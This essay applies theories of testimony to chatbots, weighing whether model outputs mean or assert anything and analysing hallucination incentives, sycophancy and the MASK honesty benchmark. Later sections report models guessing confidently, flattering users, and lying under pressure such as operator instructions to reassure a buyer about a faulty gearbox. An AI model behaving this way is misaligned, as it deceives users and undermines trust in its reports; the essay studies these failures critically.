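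This calculation assumes that the entries Sam can check are a fair sample of the rest. A novelist may describe a real forest accurately and invent everything that happens there, and a deceiver has good reason to tell the truth wherever Sam can check. So Sam needs to know something about why the alien wrote the diary before he can infer much about the tigers from his successful checks.

### Does the presumption do any work among humans?

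In "Martians and Meetings", Fricker makes a separate objection, that the presumption is unnecessary even if it is sound. Adults who hear testimony typically have "a wealth of empirical knowledge relevant to the assessment of that testimony" (quoted in Malagutti), so they don't need a principle for hearers who lack such knowledge. She also thinks a theory of testimony should start from actual practices of using language and the norms that govern them. Because Burge starts from rational minds in the abstract, she thinks he tells us little about how people learn from one another.

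Burge can accept much of this. He doubts that the Principle alone settles much for anyone over the age of eleven. In a passage that Graham quotes, he says that the general support for a speaker's credibility comes from rationality, while further evidence usually supports "specific elaborations" on her competence, sincerity or rationality. On this view, the presumption is the minimum part of a hearer's warrant and is the same in every context. What the hearer knows about Spokane or car dealers adds to that minimum. Graham explains that Burge allows a priori and empirical elements to contribute to the same warrant.

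Malagutti defends a similar answer with a scoring system, which he offers only as an illustration. If the entitlement is worth 2 points and the hearer's evidence is worth 3, the hearer's belief has 5 points in its favour. The evidence has not replaced the entitlement, so the entitlement still supports the belief.

Warrants do sometimes add up like this, as when two independent witnesses give the same account. But general information often stops mattering once we have more specific information of the same kind. Suppose 70% of all assertions by rational beings are true, and 98% of what humans say about their home towns is true. A hearer who knows both figures should be 98% confident that the stranger grew up in Spokane. Her being rational shouldn't raise his confidence further, since everyone the 98% figure covers is rational too.

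Burge would say that an entitlement isn't a statistic. It explains why a hearer may believe the stranger even if he never thinks about how often people tell the truth. Explaining that is a real task for a theory of knowledge, despite Fricker's complaint. Malagutti also replies that the theory of knowledge isn't only about humans. But explaining why a belief is warranted is different from helping someone decide whom to believe, and the minimum gives an adult among other humans little help with that decision. Only small children and Sam would have to rely on it alone. Most children have parents who care about them and tell them the truth, whereas Sam can rely only on the alien's ability to write an intelligible sentence.

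## Judging whether a system trained on text is a rational source

Sam could at least be sure that some creature had written the diary. Someone who asks a chatbot about the weather in Spokane gets an equally intelligible answer, such as that the city has much less rain than Seattle, but he may wonder whether anyone is telling him this. Burge's argument begins by inferring a rational source from an intelligible message, so it fails at its first step if the chatbot's answer has no such source.

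Chatbots of this kind run on language models, which are large networks of simple computing units that learn from text. Developers build them in two stages, which Millière and Buckner describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). In pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of text that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors. The pretrained network can continue almost any text plausibly but cannot reliably hold a conversation. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations, and then on answers that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Philosophers often judge a model that has only been pretrained differently from one that has also been post-trained.

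### Computers in Burge's argument

Burge discussed machines in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he extended his account of testimony to how we know that there are other minds and to what people learn with the help of computers. He sees these subjects as closely related because intelligible speech is a sign of a mind and computers can print intelligible sentences.

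The four-colour theorem shows the difficulty. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border match. They used a computer to check far more cases than they could have checked by hand. When the machine prints that a case has passed, a mathematician understands the message, and the Acceptance Principle seems to let her believe it, but it isn't obvious what the rational source is.

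If the computer itself has to be the source, it must have beliefs and intentions, and hardly anyone would say that a map-checking program does. The argument works better if the printout, like the clock face, is a sign of the people behind the machine. Appel and Haken understood what a valid check was and arranged for the computer to carry it out, so the result depends on their reasoning even though they did not follow every case. Burge's phrase "resources for reason" covers memory, which is not itself a reasoner, and it could cover a computer in a similar sense.

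A language model fits this pattern less well. Its developers can explain the procedure that set its weights, but nobody wrote a rule for answering questions about Spokane or worked out in advance why the sentence about rainfall should be true. So either the model is itself a rational source, or its answers are less direct and less certain evidence of other people's reason than Appel and Haken's printout was.

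### Does the output mean anything?

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models produce intelligible messages at all. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she sees something in the window and takes it for the animal. It is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone around her assumes she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what she said. Hattangadi and Schoubye think the point holds for all words, since any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages and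 something has to connect the speaker to one of them. They don't require Sita to think about this connection, only that her thought about the animal explain why she spoke as she did.

A New Yorker asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University remembers which train stops near the university and gives that answer because she believes it. Hattangadi and Schoubye find nothing similar in a language model, which breaks the question into tokens, converts them to numbers and calculates which token is likely to come next. The same type of network can learn from brain scans or sequences of amino acids, and they see no way for it to register that its numbers stand for words.

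Two details of Hattangadi and Schoubye's argument are open to challenge. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning is intended. But as Millière and Buckner explain, only the initial encoding is the same. Each layer of the network then revises it in light of the surrounding words, so the network's state for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattangadi and Schoubye also argue that a system trained to predict tokens could have beliefs only about tokens. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy", because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The same reasoning would imply that people, whom natural selection shaped for reproduction, think only about reproduction.

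There is also evidence that training on sequences can produce a representation of what the sequences are about. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes a network trained only to predict legal moves in Othello that developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed. Reynolds warns against generalising from this result, because a list of moves completely determines the position, while ordinary text rarely determines the facts it describes.

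The most direct reply to Hattangadi and Schoubye comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. In an example they report from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano, and her only belief about him is false, because the proof was Gödel's. But when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she is still talking about Peano, because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model does the same, since its training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and this history is enough to connect the model's words to those things.

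Hattangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but say that Lucy must also intend to use the name as the website did. They quote Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that if ordinary speakers have such an intention, it must be very slight. They admit that they see no clear argument for or against the view that models can have it.

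Hattangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes exactly the text we write but means something wildly different by it. A model trained on that community's text would have the same weights and output as one trained on ours, so they conclude that a model's output is not sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept the example and still say that the two models' words differ in meaning because their histories differ. Externalists already say this about people whose brains are alike but whose surroundings differ, so the reply has a good chance of success, at least for names and common nouns.

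It does not help Burge much, though. He reasoned that a speaker who can express a thought must have beliefs and intentions. If words can get their meaning from their history alone, a meaningful sentence shows only that rational people once used those words, not that whatever produced the sentence is rational. The inference from meaning to rationality is no stronger if Hattangadi and Schoubye are right that readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced it, much as someone might read a sentence into an ant's trail. On that account, the rational source is part of the pretence, so the meaning gives the reader no evidence that the actual source is rational.

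*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) develops the idea of pretence further and calls chatbots' outputs "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". Its best-known case is ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded, but Mallory thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in make-believe, as people are at the theatre. Mallory's account of the secretary is kinder and more plausible, but many people who now use chatbots to plan a journey don't seem to be imagining anything, and may not have asked themselves what they are reading.

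### Does the system assert anything?

The Acceptance Principle covers what someone presents as true, so it isn't enough for a sentence to have a meaning. The example sentences in a grammar book have meanings, but nobody is asserting them.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) require that an asserter's outputs have descriptive functions, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. They argue that a model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. A model fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but still can't assert anything because nobody can sanction it.

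This requirement matters to hearers. The man with the faulty gearbox had a penalty to fear, and a buyer who knew the penalty could estimate how far to trust him. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes the related point that readers want people to stake their reputations on what they publicly assert. A user can give a chatbot's answer a bad rating, and the developers may use the rating in later training. But a penalty deters only something that can foresee it and has something to lose, and a rating probably does not affect the model in that way. Still, the requirement may not belong in a definition of assertion. If a dying man with no reputation left to protect tells his nurse where he hid the money, he has surely asserted something, although Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she can still blame him.

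Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from moral philosophy. He uses "assertion" as a technical term for the speech by which people give their word and so pass on knowledge in a shared inquiry. Assertion in this sense requires the ability to cooperate. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, which means that she gives the other person's goal in the conversation its proper weight when she decides what to say, and acts accordingly.

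Almotahari tests for this respect indirectly. He argues that respect within a joint activity creates a duty to return it, because someone who benefits from a partner's consideration and gives none back is free riding. You owe a person an explanation if you walk away while she is mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. So the chatbot cannot have had discursive respect for you, or any functional equivalent. Almotahari concludes that the models of early 2025 could not make assertions.

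The judgement about the browser tab is hard to dispute, but it may have another explanation. Almotahari suggests that we owe models no respect because they can't be made to feel small, so disrespect can't harm them. If that is the reason, we would owe no respect even to a system disposed to give our goals their proper weight. Almotahari also allows that some forms of respect don't have to be returned, and that a carer can have discursive respect for a small child who isn't bound to reciprocate. The test therefore seems to be better evidence of a chatbot's moral standing than of how it produces its answers.

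Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, take the opposite view. Their example is an announcement over an airport loudspeaker. If it is an assertion when an employee makes it, they see no reason to deny that it is one when a computer makes it, since it has the same function and passengers learn from it in the same way. But passengers believe the announcement largely because the airport stands behind it, whoever or whatever produces the sound. The example therefore shows that a computer can deliver an assertion, but not that the computer itself is asserting anything.

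A reader who doesn't know that a machine produced a text may be entitled to take it as an assertion, just as someone in the next room may be entitled to take the parrot's remark as one. Once he knows, he has to consider whether anybody has presented anything as true, and these arguments give him grounds to doubt that anybody has. Those grounds are contestable, but the Principle no longer applies as simply as it did to the stranger.

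### Is it rational, even thinly?

A system might form beliefs and choose sensibly among actions without asserting anything. Fricker had Martians in mind, but she was willing to grant that anyone who sends a message is rational in this thin sense.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, because she falls short of a standard that applies to her. A toaster is arational, because no such standard applies to it. Before anyone can ask how rational a language model is, they have to show that standards of rationality apply to it.

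Whether a system trained on text is a rational source depends on whether it has beliefs, and storing information is not enough for having beliefs. People can learn facts from a dictionary, or from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything. According to Hofweber and colleagues, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. If you are not the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with imagining that you are, but a belief that you are would be defective.

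By this standard, they think a model with only pretraining has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. Those states are supposed to help it predict text, and a false but simpler picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better. This would apply to the network that learned Othello, whose representation of the board was useful for predicting moves. For a similar reason, the demand for coherence does not apply. People learn from a world without contradictions, whereas a model learns from text full of them and may have to be incoherent to capture that text faithfully.

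Post-training can change this. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if people reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states may acquire the function of being true, so they can be beliefs and ought to cohere. Giving the model a camera, or training it on text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect. They acknowledge the worry that raters reward what they believe to be true, which would connect the model to the facts only through the raters' opinions.

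Burge could not adopt this account as it stands, because he denies that natural selection gives beliefs their function of being true, and selection by raters seems no more able to do so. On his view, we would first have to establish that the model's states are beliefs, which would also establish that they have this function.

Suppose that some models do have beliefs. Their coherence is then something researchers can measure, and Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to work out how strongly a model believes a claim. They ask it whether the claim is the case and look at the probabilities it gives to different replies. The strength of the belief is the probability of assenting divided by the probability of either assenting or dissenting:

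credence = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

For example, a model asked whether Spokane is drier than Seattle might give a total probability of 0.54 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.06 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.40 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence that Spokane is drier is 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.9. If it is coherent, its credence that Spokane is *not* drier should be 0.1. Suppose that, when asked whether Spokane is not drier, it gives 0.12 to assent and 0.36 to dissent, so that its credence is 0.12 ÷ 0.48 = 0.25. The two credences add up to 1.15. A gambler with those credences would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if Spokane is drier and 25 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it isn't, and would lose 15 cents either way.

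This measure also explains how a model can have coherent credences and still answer the same question differently on different days. Hattangadi and Schoubye note that a model usually picks its next token partly at random, so it can contradict itself from one conversation to the next. If it replies in proportion to its probabilities, a model with a credence of 0.9 in a claim will deny it in about one in ten of the conversations in which it answers. But a person who is 90% sure that Spokane is drier doesn't tell one in ten of the people who ask that it isn't. Coherent probabilities therefore don't guarantee that the one answer a reader sees expresses what the model mostly "believes".

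Hofweber and colleagues add that their measure would not work for a model that had learned to lie, because it equates what a model believes with how it answers. The measure can therefore test whether a model's answers are coherent, but not whether they are sincere.

Thin rationality also covers choice. An agent who maximises expected utility can't prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Researchers can test a model for such cycles by offering it options in pairs, but they need to use enough options. With three options, only two of the eight possible patterns of choice form a cycle, so a system that chose at random would look consistent 75% of the time. With five options there are ten pairs, and random choices would produce a consistent ranking only 12% of the time. Chance wouldn't explain why a model ranked most sets of five consistently, however the questions were worded.

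Even then it might not have preferences. A program that always picked whichever option came first in the alphabet would get a perfect score. Millière and Buckner warn more generally that models can succeed at a task for the wrong reasons, for instance because the test resembles their training text. A trivial change in wording may then make them fail. They recommend combining careful experiments with interventions on the network itself. For example, researchers have erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal states and found that the model then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. If a similar intervention on a supposed belief changed a model's answers and choices together, as changing a person's mind would, that would be much better evidence than consistent answers alone.

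So a model with post-training is quite possibly thinly rational, and one with only pretraining is less likely to be. But we can't tell whether a model is thinly rational from the fact that its sentences make sense, since both kinds of model produce such sentences. And showing that a model is thinly rational would take the reader only to Fricker's second stage, which the car salesman also reaches.

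### The people behind the text

Even if the model is not a rational source, it might preserve what rational people have said, as memory preserves beliefs on Burge's account. Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to a photocopier, which can produce a meaningful copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* without intending anything.

The comparison suits some outputs better than others. Models memorise some passages word for word, according to Millière and Buckner, and reading one of those is much like reading a copy. But models also produce sentences that appear nowhere in their training text. Suppose one website states that the city museum closes on Mondays and another that the railway museum closes at four, and a chatbot answers that the railway museum closes on Mondays. Both writers were honest and competent, but neither made that claim, so the model has not preserved anyone's assertion.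 People also combine what they have heard into new conclusions, and when they do it well, their own reasoning supports the result. To say the same of a model, we would have to ask whether it reasons, which the indirect route was meant to avoid.

Reynolds gives a more careful account of what a model can inherit. He calls an output answerable to its subject to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces or whether people keep accepting it. Chemists who write about lead contamination have had instruments and colleagues to correct them. If the effects of those corrections survive in the training text and the trained model, the model's output is indirectly answerable to the facts about lead. But the corrections must have come from checking claims against the facts, because propaganda, which is shaped by its effect on an audience, can leave equally persistent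 traces in a model.

The same sentence, with the same meaning, can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust. In one of Reynolds's examples, a laboratory reports that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. If the figure comes from a calibrated test, someone could discover a fault in the instrument and withdraw the figure. If a model trained on text alone produces the figure because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, the sample has had no effect on it.

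After training, new facts can reach the model's answers only if someone provides a route, such as a search engine, a sensor or a program that runs and tests code. Many systems now have such routes, and Reynolds treats the model with text alone as a limiting case. He concludes that a model "inherits artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It doesn't take responsibility for its claims, as a speaker does, or trust other people's claims, as a hearer does.

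A library also holds the artifacts of testimony and has no standing as a testifier, but its books name their authors. Reynolds hypothesizes that models will preserve general patterns better than exact quotations, identifiers and sources. If he is right, models tend to lose the details a reader needs to trace a claim back to someone who knew it. Burge's account of knowledge from testimony requires such a person somewhere in the chain. A reader of the sentence about Spokane can reasonably guess that there were many such people, but he is relying on his knowledge of the subject and the internet, the kind of background knowledge that Fricker said adults use anyway.

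The other people behind the output are those who build or deploy the model. An airline that answers customers through a chatbot might itself be asserting, by proxy, whatever the chatbot produces. Butlin and Viebahn discuss such proxy assertions, and according to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most researchers on the subject assign responsibility for chatbots' speech to their owners in some such way. The paper objects that we can't make sense of our conversations with chatbots without attributing the speech to the chatbots themselves, so we must either broaden our idea of responsibility or deny that chatbots really speak.

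The proxy view is convincing where an owner adopts particular statements. An airline can decide what its chatbot should tell people about refunds, check that it does so and accept the consequences if it doesn't. But the developer of a general-purpose model has never considered most of the sentences it will produce, and can sincerely offer only a general assurance, such as that its answers are usually accurate. A reader who relies on that assurance believes the developer about the model, and must then infer that a particular answer is probably accurate. A customer who copies the answer into a letter and signs it goes further than the developer, because he asserts it himself.

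### Reliable instruments without reason

A thermometer has no beliefs, asserts nothing and is neither rational nor irrational, yet people learn the temperature from it. Almotahari suggests that language models may be like reliable clocks, and borrows Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, from which we can tell things. Mallory likewise compares chatbots to scientific instruments, and thinks it may sometimes be more rational to trust a chatbot than a person. Even Hattangadi and Schoubye, who consider these systems' outputs meaningless, agree that people gain knowledge from them. For example, if you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies that bats can, you will take "bat" to stand for the animal, and you may learn something true.

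A reader who decides that a chatbot is not a rational source loses Burge's reason for believing it, but does not thereby gain a reason to disbelieve it. To believe it, he needs the kind of reason he has for believing a thermometer, which comes from what people have found by checking. An intelligible reading is not enough, since a broken thermometer displays a number as legibly as a working one. Reynolds describes how thermometer readings, calibration standards and estimates of normal body temperature have corrected one another over time. A parent who takes a child's temperature benefits from that history without knowing much about it.

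Language models are harder to check than thermometers because they have no single task. Reynolds points out that a system that "answers medical questions reliably" may do well on questions that published guidelines settle and badly on those that depend on a particular patient's present state. Suppose that a test has 90 questions of the first kind and 10 of the second, and the system gets 95% of the first and 40% of the second right. Its overall score of 89.5% is accurate for the test but would badly mislead a doctor asking about the patient in front of her. She needs to know how accurate the system is on questions like hers, and she has to decide which questions are similar enough to count.

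Arationality would also remove one reason for suspicion, because a system without beliefs or aims can't lie. Its training may still have left it with errors that readers find easy to believe. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high also errs without any intent to deceive, and its owner can correct for the error once he knows about it. If the system turns out to be thinly rational, its readers will have to ask what its aims are, just as the buyer had to ask about the seller's.

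## Judging whether such a system's statements may be presumed true

People design thermometers to track temperature. Someone who asks a chatbot about the weather in Spokane would like to know whether anything in how developers make language models similarly directs their statements toward truth. Burge's second step, from a rational source to a truthful one, raises the same question. Whether the user regards the chatbot as a thinly rational speaker or as an instrument without reason, he needs an answer.

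The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine could have states resembling beliefs but, unlike a person, could not be insincere. If it produced a statement that did not match its inner state, this would be "merely a case of breakdown". Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), who describe this argument in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, infer that a machine in working order would produce only true statements, provided that someone had designed it to do so. It is doubtful that language models meet this condition, because each stage of their training rewards something that only partly coincides with truth.

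### Prediction rewards matching the text

In pretraining, the network's penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that actually came next. A probability of 0.7 results in a penalty of about 0.36, and a probability of 0.05 results in a penalty of about 3.

Suppose that 70% of the relevant passages in the training text answer a question correctly and 30% repeat a common mistake. A network that gives the mistake a probability of 0.3 has an average penalty of

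(0.7 × 0.36) + (0.3 × 1.20) ≈ 0.61.

A network that favoured the truth, and gave the mistake a probability of only 0.05, would do worse:

(0.7 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 3.00) ≈ 0.93.

When three in ten writers make a mistake, an ideal predictor gives that mistake a probability of 0.3, because no other probability does better. If the system picks its answers in proportion to its probabilities, it will repeat the mistake to three readers in ten. Always picking the most likely answer would avoid the mistake here, but where most writers make the same mistake, the system would repeat it to every reader.

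Magnus concludes in *On trusting chatbots* that everything a chatbot produces is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which covers speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Magnus says that telling a chatbot to answer truthfully only nudges it towards different text. This fairly describes what prediction rewards. But a system that is indifferent to truth can still be reliable, as thermometers are, and a nudge towards the kind of text that careful people write might be useful.

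Removing mistakes from the training text would help, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a network trained on entirely true text can still produce plausible falsehoods, which they call hallucinations. Their proof connects producing true statements with recognising them. Any network that assigns probabilities to statements can also sort them, by classing a statement as valid if its probability is above some threshold. They show that the network's rate of false statements must be at least about twice its rate of sorting errors. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the network cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it will often produce a wrong one.

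How often this happens can be estimated with a method adapted from Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that appear only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a network with only pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from this minimum. They total about two percentage points, leaving about 18%, if there are 100 million training examples and the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is true of birthdays but not of spelling or grammar. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because many writers mention it.

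Kalai and colleagues do not discuss testimony, but their result suggests that a system trained to predict text can lack even the conditional reliability that Graham granted to testimony. Even if its training text is true, the system can make false statements about facts that appear there only once or not at all.

Hallucination is not inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else. But it would predict text very badly. A system that has learned to predict text well must therefore learn at some later stage when to say "I don't know".

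### Scores and ratings

Later training could teach this, but the tests developers use to judge their models often reward the opposite. Suppose a model's best guess has a 0.2 chance of being right. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. If the test also deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so admitting ignorance is better. In general, if a test deducts *L* points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

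Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give it partial credit, but the scoring guide suggested that it might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, and add that outside school people learn the value of admitting uncertainty. Their explanation is plausible, but they attribute much of the problem to public tests, and three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A developer can also penalise wrong answers in its own training, whatever the public tests reward.

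A thinly rational student who cares only about marks would guess too. Burge said that a rational person would not make assertions on matters where she is not competent, but this student has a reason to, since a guess may earn her marks. She is like the man with the faulty gearbox, except that she doesn't know the truth. A language model can end up guessing without wanting marks. If developers keep the versions that score well, they will tend to keep versions that guess, and a reader sees the same confident answer either way.

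Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Developers also train models by rewarding output that people rate highly. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that this training induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users. A researcher who presents her interpretation and asks for criticism may get her own opinion back. Reynolds expects training on people's preferences to improve a model's conversation before it does much to make the model's output answerable to the facts.

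Ratings can still favour truth on the whole. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. In 60 pairs they know the facts and choose the true answer. In the other 40 they choose whichever answer is more persuasive or closer to their own opinion, and in 25 of these it is the false one. The ratings then favour the true answer in 75 of the 100 pairs, and training on them should make the model more truthful. But a model would get even better ratings if it were truthful where raters could check and persuasive where they couldn't. This is Faulkner's problem with the raters as hearers, since the training rewards the model for being believed. The model's falsehoods would also be where ordinary readers are least able to notice them. These invented figures show only the incentive, and we would have to measure how far a given model has learned to follow it.

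The evidence is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback reduced errors such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining. When it gave an answer a probability of 80%, the answer was right about 80% of the time. Training on rewards can worsen a model's calibration, which makes its probabilities less useful to developers for deciding when it should stay silent.

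Some tasks allow a more objective reward. For example, developers can run a model's code and reward the model if the code passes a set of tests. This trains the model to write code that passes, which is usually close to writing code that works. It does not by itself reward the model for describing accurately what the code does.

### How often the answers are wrong

Bad incentives might have only a small effect, so a reader also needs measurements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They also tried a simple remedy. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the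 first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives each model's score with and without a deduction of 1 point for each error. The difference between the two scores is the share of questions the model got wrong. The table shows how often the answers a reader would see were right, calculated using that share.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of its answers that were right | Right, with the remedy | Wrong, with the remedy | Share right, with the remedy |
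|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 72% | 61% | 9% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 53% | 42% | 14% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 51% | 36% | 15% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 55% | 34% | 20% | 63% |

The remedy removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5. Every model also gave fewer right answers with the remedy, so each does worse on a test that counts only right answers. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison of the companies, and the developers have since released newer models. The test questions are also much harder than most questions people ask. Still, the results show that these models could write fluent answers to questions they were quite likely to get wrong.

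A second comparison shows that choosing a system by its accuracy score can lead a reader to the one more likely to give him false answers. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors.

The models did respond when the question stated how the test would reward silence and penalize errors. With a 1-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. So the prompt's wording can improve accuracy more than Magnus's account might suggest. But the models did not respond enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the remedy and would have done better to answer nothing.

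Other tests tell models more clearly that they can decline to answer. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about 200 invented microbe names and told them they could reply "NA" for unknown species. The models treated an invented microbe as real in about a third of the 11,399 replies. The rate varied from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to 92% for a small version of Llama, Meta's family of models. GPT-5-nano's low rate fits OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which calls it a common misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucinating.

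GPT-5 recognised 97.5% of the invented microbes as unknown. On SimpleQA, a model of the same name declined to answer only about 7% of the questions and got 44% wrong. The two tests differ in subject and wording, and a model could get a perfect score on the invented names by answering "NA" to everything. Even so, a reader who had seen only the first result would have badly misjudged how GPT-5 would behave on SimpleQA.

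### How often the answers contradict what the model "believes"

An error on SimpleQA may be an honest mistake, to the extent that a model can make one. To measure insincerity, researchers need to know what the model would say without pressure to say something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) attempts this with 1,500 examples and measures honesty separately from accuracy.

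Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies are consistent, they count as the model's belief. The researchers then put the model in a situation that gives it some incentive to say something false. Another model reads the replies and records the position the first model took in each. A reply under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, even if the belief was false and the reply happened to be true. If the model avoids the question or has no consistent belief, its reply does not count as a lie.

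*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. They include asking a model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and testing whether it will stand by a false statement it has already made. In another, private instructions give the model facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. For example, a car dealer's instructions to its chatbot might say that a gearbox is faulty and that customers need reassurance. Because the instructions state the facts, there is no need to ask about the model's beliefs.

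Among the ten models in the published ranking, all from 2024 or early 2025, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. No model gave an explicitly honest reply in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly. They also tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty.

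These figures are too high to use as estimates of how often models lie to ordinary users. According to Scale Labs, people wrote the prompts adversarially, testing them on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. In most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts directly ask the model to contradict its beliefs, and in the disinformation category about half do. A model that writes a false press release on request is doing something harmful, but it may not be deceiving the person who asked. The automated scoring also agreed with human labels in only 86.4% of 150 sampled cases.

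The benchmark can also err by counting a dishonest model as honest. It treats a model's neutral replies as its real beliefs, so it would miss a falsehood that the model told both with and without pressure. It is good at detecting falsehoods that appear only when a situation calls for them, like those of a salesman who talks frankly to his friends.

Williams's idea that machine falsehood is always a breakdown fits these results badly. A chatbot that reassures the buyer because the dealer's instructions encourage it to is following instructions, which its training rewarded. Whether or not we call this lying, it creates the same problem for the buyer as a dishonest salesman, because the chatbot has the correct information and still misleads him.

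Later results are better. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that more capable models are no more honest, and reports that the "Thinking" version of Claude 4 Sonnet avoided lying in 95% of cases. The post adds that the correlation between capability and honesty is not very strong, and criticises the score for counting evasions as successes. A model that lies in 5% of cases gets the same score whether it is honest in the other 95% or honest in 30% and evasive in 65%. In the earlier results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and was honest in at most 46%, so it must have been evasive or without a consistent belief in at least 27%. Evasive answers don't mislead a reader, but the reader learns nothing from them.

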